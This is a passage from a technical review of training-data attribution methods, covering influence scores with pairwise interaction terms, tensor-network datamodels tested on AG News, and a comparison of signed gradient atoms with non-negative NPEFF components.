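Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. On insecure code it eliminated the side effect, but it needed three passes over the data to reach a task score of 92.3%. After two passes, the length of the ordinary run, its score was 86.2%. The results support the claim that the leading direction accounted for much of the unwanted behaviour in these models.

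The assumptions fit a text classifier less well. In MNLI, word overlap points to the correct label in some pairs and the wrong one in others, and most pairs don't fit the overlap rule, so the strengths $\alpha_i$ would not all be positive and the shortcut need not dominate the update. In a two-class head, every gradient is a multiple of $(1, -1)$ times a summary vector, so the update has rank one. Its leading direction is everything the head learned in the first run, including the task.

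### Why single scores don't add up

Adding influence scores to predict the effect of a group relies on two straight-line approximations: the parameters move in proportion to the weight removed, and the test loss changes in proportion to that movement. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* replaces the second approximation with a quadratic one. If $S$ is the removed group, $u_m = H^{-1} g_m$ is the parameter shift for example $m$, and $H_{\text{test}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss, then

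$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m \in S} I(m, \text{test}) + \frac{1}{2n^2} \sum_{a, b \in S} u_a^\top H_{\text{test}}\, u_b$$

The second sum has one term for every pair of examples. In logistic regression, each term is the product of the model's errors on the two texts and the similarity of their features. If two similar texts have the same label, their errors have the same sign, so the term is positive and adding both to the training data helps less than their separate scores suggest. If their labels differ, the term is negative, and the texts complement each other by helping to locate the boundary between the classes.

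In the toy model, the extra term helps for some groups and hurts for others:

| Removed "good" reviews | Plain sum | With pair terms | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | +0.083 | +0.094 | +0.118 |
| Two positive | +0.167 | +0.208 | +0.405 |
| The negative one | −0.250 | −0.156 | −0.288 |
| The negative one and one positive | −0.167 | −0.125 | −0.288 |

The correction has the right sign when positive reviews are removed, but it recovers only a small part of the missing effect. It makes the other two predictions worse. These removals move the parameters very far, and the formula still underestimates the distance.

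The method did better on larger datasets. On six combinations of image or tabular data with models no larger than a small convolutional network, adding the pair terms raised the rank correlation with retraining every time, by up to 0.67. None of the models was a text model. The removed groups consisted of similar examples, for which plain sums are known to fail.

A separate experiment selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, once for each of seven tasks. The average score was 63.00 with random selection, 57.31 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.85 with selection that used the pair terms. In smaller tests on images, the examples with the highest individual scores came from only a few classes. Ranking examples individually can therefore select many useful examples that make a poor training set because they repeat each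 other.

### Learning interactions from retrained models

Datamodels avoid approximating the training process by fitting a function to the results of actual retraining. Suppose that the training data consist of $d$ groups, with $z_j = 1$ if group $j$ is included and 0 otherwise. Any outcome can be written as

$$v(z) = c_0 + \sum_j c_j z_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk} z_j z_k + \dots$$

with up to $2^d$ coefficients. A linear datamodel stops after the single-group terms. Adding up fixed influence scores has the same limitation, because each group then contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set.

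*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. Training succeeds only if the data includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups have the same importance, so every pair has the same total score. But training succeeds on four of the six pairs and fails on the other two. The linear datamodeling score can't be computed here because it requires predictions that differ between subsets.

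A polynomial datamodel limits how many groups can interact. A tensor-network datamodel limits the complexity of the pattern instead. One version is a sum of $R$ products:

$$\hat v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (a_{rj} + b_{rj} z_j)$$

If a model answers a question only when all 24 groups are present, one product describes this 24-way interaction exactly. With $R = 4$, the formula has 192 parameters, compared with nearly 17 million possible subsets. The other version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

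Heidari and colleagues first tested both on an artificial reasoning task in which 24 groups supplied the facts for a chain of steps. They designed the task to contain strong interactions of the kind that tensor networks represent well. After 1,024 training runs, the error in predicting new subsets was 0.669 for the linear datamodel, 0.257 for the best alternative without tensors and 0.071 for the tensor train. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

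Their AG News experiment is closer to ordinary text classification. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on eight groups of news items, which differed in document length, duplication, wrong labels and class mix. They trained on all 256 subsets of the groups with six LoRA ranks and three random seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs, and measured the loss on held-out texts. The full set of runs gives each group's exact importance under two definitions. The Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding a group to every subset of the others, and the Shapley value averages the same effect but gives each subset size equal weight. Each method then estimated these values from 128 of the 256 outcomes.

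| Method | Banzhaf error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodel | 0.170 | 0.356 |
| Pairwise polynomial | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| Radial kernel | 0.172 | 0.337 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.174 | 0.336 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates only Shapley values | not applicable | 0.123 |

The errors are medians, relative to the size of the true values. The tensor train beat the other datamodels, but it beat the linear one by only 4% for Banzhaf values and 8% for Shapley values. KernelSHAP's Shapley error was less than half the tensor train's. When Heidari and colleagues combined results across different numbers of observed subsets, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better than tensor networks at every LoRA rank. They acknowledge that ordinary text classification need not have the structure their theory describes. The experiment measured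 the importance of single groups, so it doesn't show how well the datamodels captured interactions between groups.

The tensor train had a much larger advantage in another AG News test, which used naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, and ten groups that each contained only one news category. With 128 of the 1,024 subsets observed, the prediction error was 0.522 for the linear datamodel and 0.041 for the tensor train. Grouping the data by category creates interactions because the first group from a category introduces a class the classifier would otherwise never see, while later groups only add examples. How much the parts of a dataset interact therefore depends partly on how researchers divide it.

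### Signed atoms and non-negative components

Gradient atoms and NPEFF components both describe many examples using a limited set of directions. An atom's coefficient can be positive or negative, while NPEFF allows only non-negative coefficients and, like the Fisher matrix, doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite. The next table uses one atom and one component along each axis of the toy model and omits the sparsity penalty.

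| Review | Atom coefficients (good, dull) | Component coefficients (good, dull) |
|---|---|---|
| good, positive | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| good, negative | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dull, negative | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dull, positive | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| good but dull, negative | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5), with half of the matrix unexplained |

Atoms can show that two reviews push the same weight in opposite directions, a distinction that Fisher matrices lose. The coherence score hides this advantage. If an atom's top documents are chosen by the size of their coefficients, regardless of sign, the four "good" reviews have an average cosine of zero, even though a single atom describes them perfectly. An atom's overall sign is also arbitrary, which is why Rosser had to steer in both directions.

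The last row also shows that a gradient combining two factors is their weighted sum, but the corresponding Fisher matrix also contains products of the two. Non-negative multiples of the separate components can't produce these products. In a two-class task, where each Fisher matrix has rank one, an exact non-negative sum can use only components parallel to the text's gradient. NPEFF can still assign several components to a text in this case, but only as an approximation.

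With more classes, Fisher components have the advantage of covering the contrasts between all labels. They also can't cancel each other out, whereas a large positive and a large negative atom can combine into a small gradient that resembles neither. Atoms are more directly connected to the training data, but Rosser computes the gradients after fine-tuning. The gradients therefore measure how each document would change the finished model, which may differ from its effect earlier in training. Scaling the gradients to length 1 also magnifies the tiny ones from examples that the model has fully learned.

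In the closest existing comparison, Matena and Raffel used the singular value decomposition (SVD) of gradients as a baseline for NPEFF. As with sparse atoms, SVD coefficients can have either sign. When they perturbed the model, the SVD components were much less selective than NPEFF's. But the SVD doesn't require sparse coefficients and forces its directions to be orthogonal, so its weak results don't show how sparse atoms would perform on the same classifier.
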